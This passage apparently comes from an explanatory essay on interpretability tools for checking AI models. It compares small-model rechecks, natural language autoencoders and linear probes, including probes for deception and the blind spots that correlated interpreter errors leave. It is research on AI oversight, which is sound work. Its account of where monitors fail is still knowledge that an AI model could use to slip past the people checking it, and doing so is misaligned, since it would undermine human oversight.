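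Small models may be more useful for finding cases to recheck. At these error rates and a correlation of 0.07, a small model would disagree with about 57% of a leading model's mistakes. But it would also disagree with a third of the leading model's correct verdicts, so only about 18% of the disagreements would involve a mistake by the leading model. Identifying those mistakes would require people or interventions.

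An unrelated interpreter may also be harder to train as a verbalizer than a copy of the subject model, which starts with the same internal representations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether NLAs based on Qwen3-8B reveal information that the model does not give when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the essay. A copy is therefore not limited to what the subject model reports. One possible compromise is to have a copy write the descriptions and an unrelated model check them.

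Weaker models are not necessarily better understood, because a language model with eight billion weights is still far too complicated to follow in full. A linear probe is a better example of a simple tool. It multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A high score from a probe means the property it looks for is probably present. A probe cannot invent an explanation, and it doesn't inherit a language model's usual wording or assumptions about the world. It can catch some mistakes that a more capable interpreter makes consistently. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments, a simple classifier found secret words in the internal activations of oracles that failed to name them.

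But people can understand a probe's arithmetic without knowing what its weights detect. If all the training examples of deception are also role-play, the probe may detect role-play instead of deception. A probe also needs examples with known answers, and can only test for something people have already thought of. An NLA can suggest a possibility nobody had considered, and a probe can then test it if researchers can construct suitable examples.

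Most of these checks reduce false alarms, and people can in principle follow up every flag. Features that no interpreter flags are a harder problem. In the example, the first interpreter misses 1,000 features that matter. A second one would find 900 of them if its errors were independent of the first's, but only 360 if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. Without a second interpreter, people could check random features among the 941,500 that the first did not flag, but only about one in 940 would matter.
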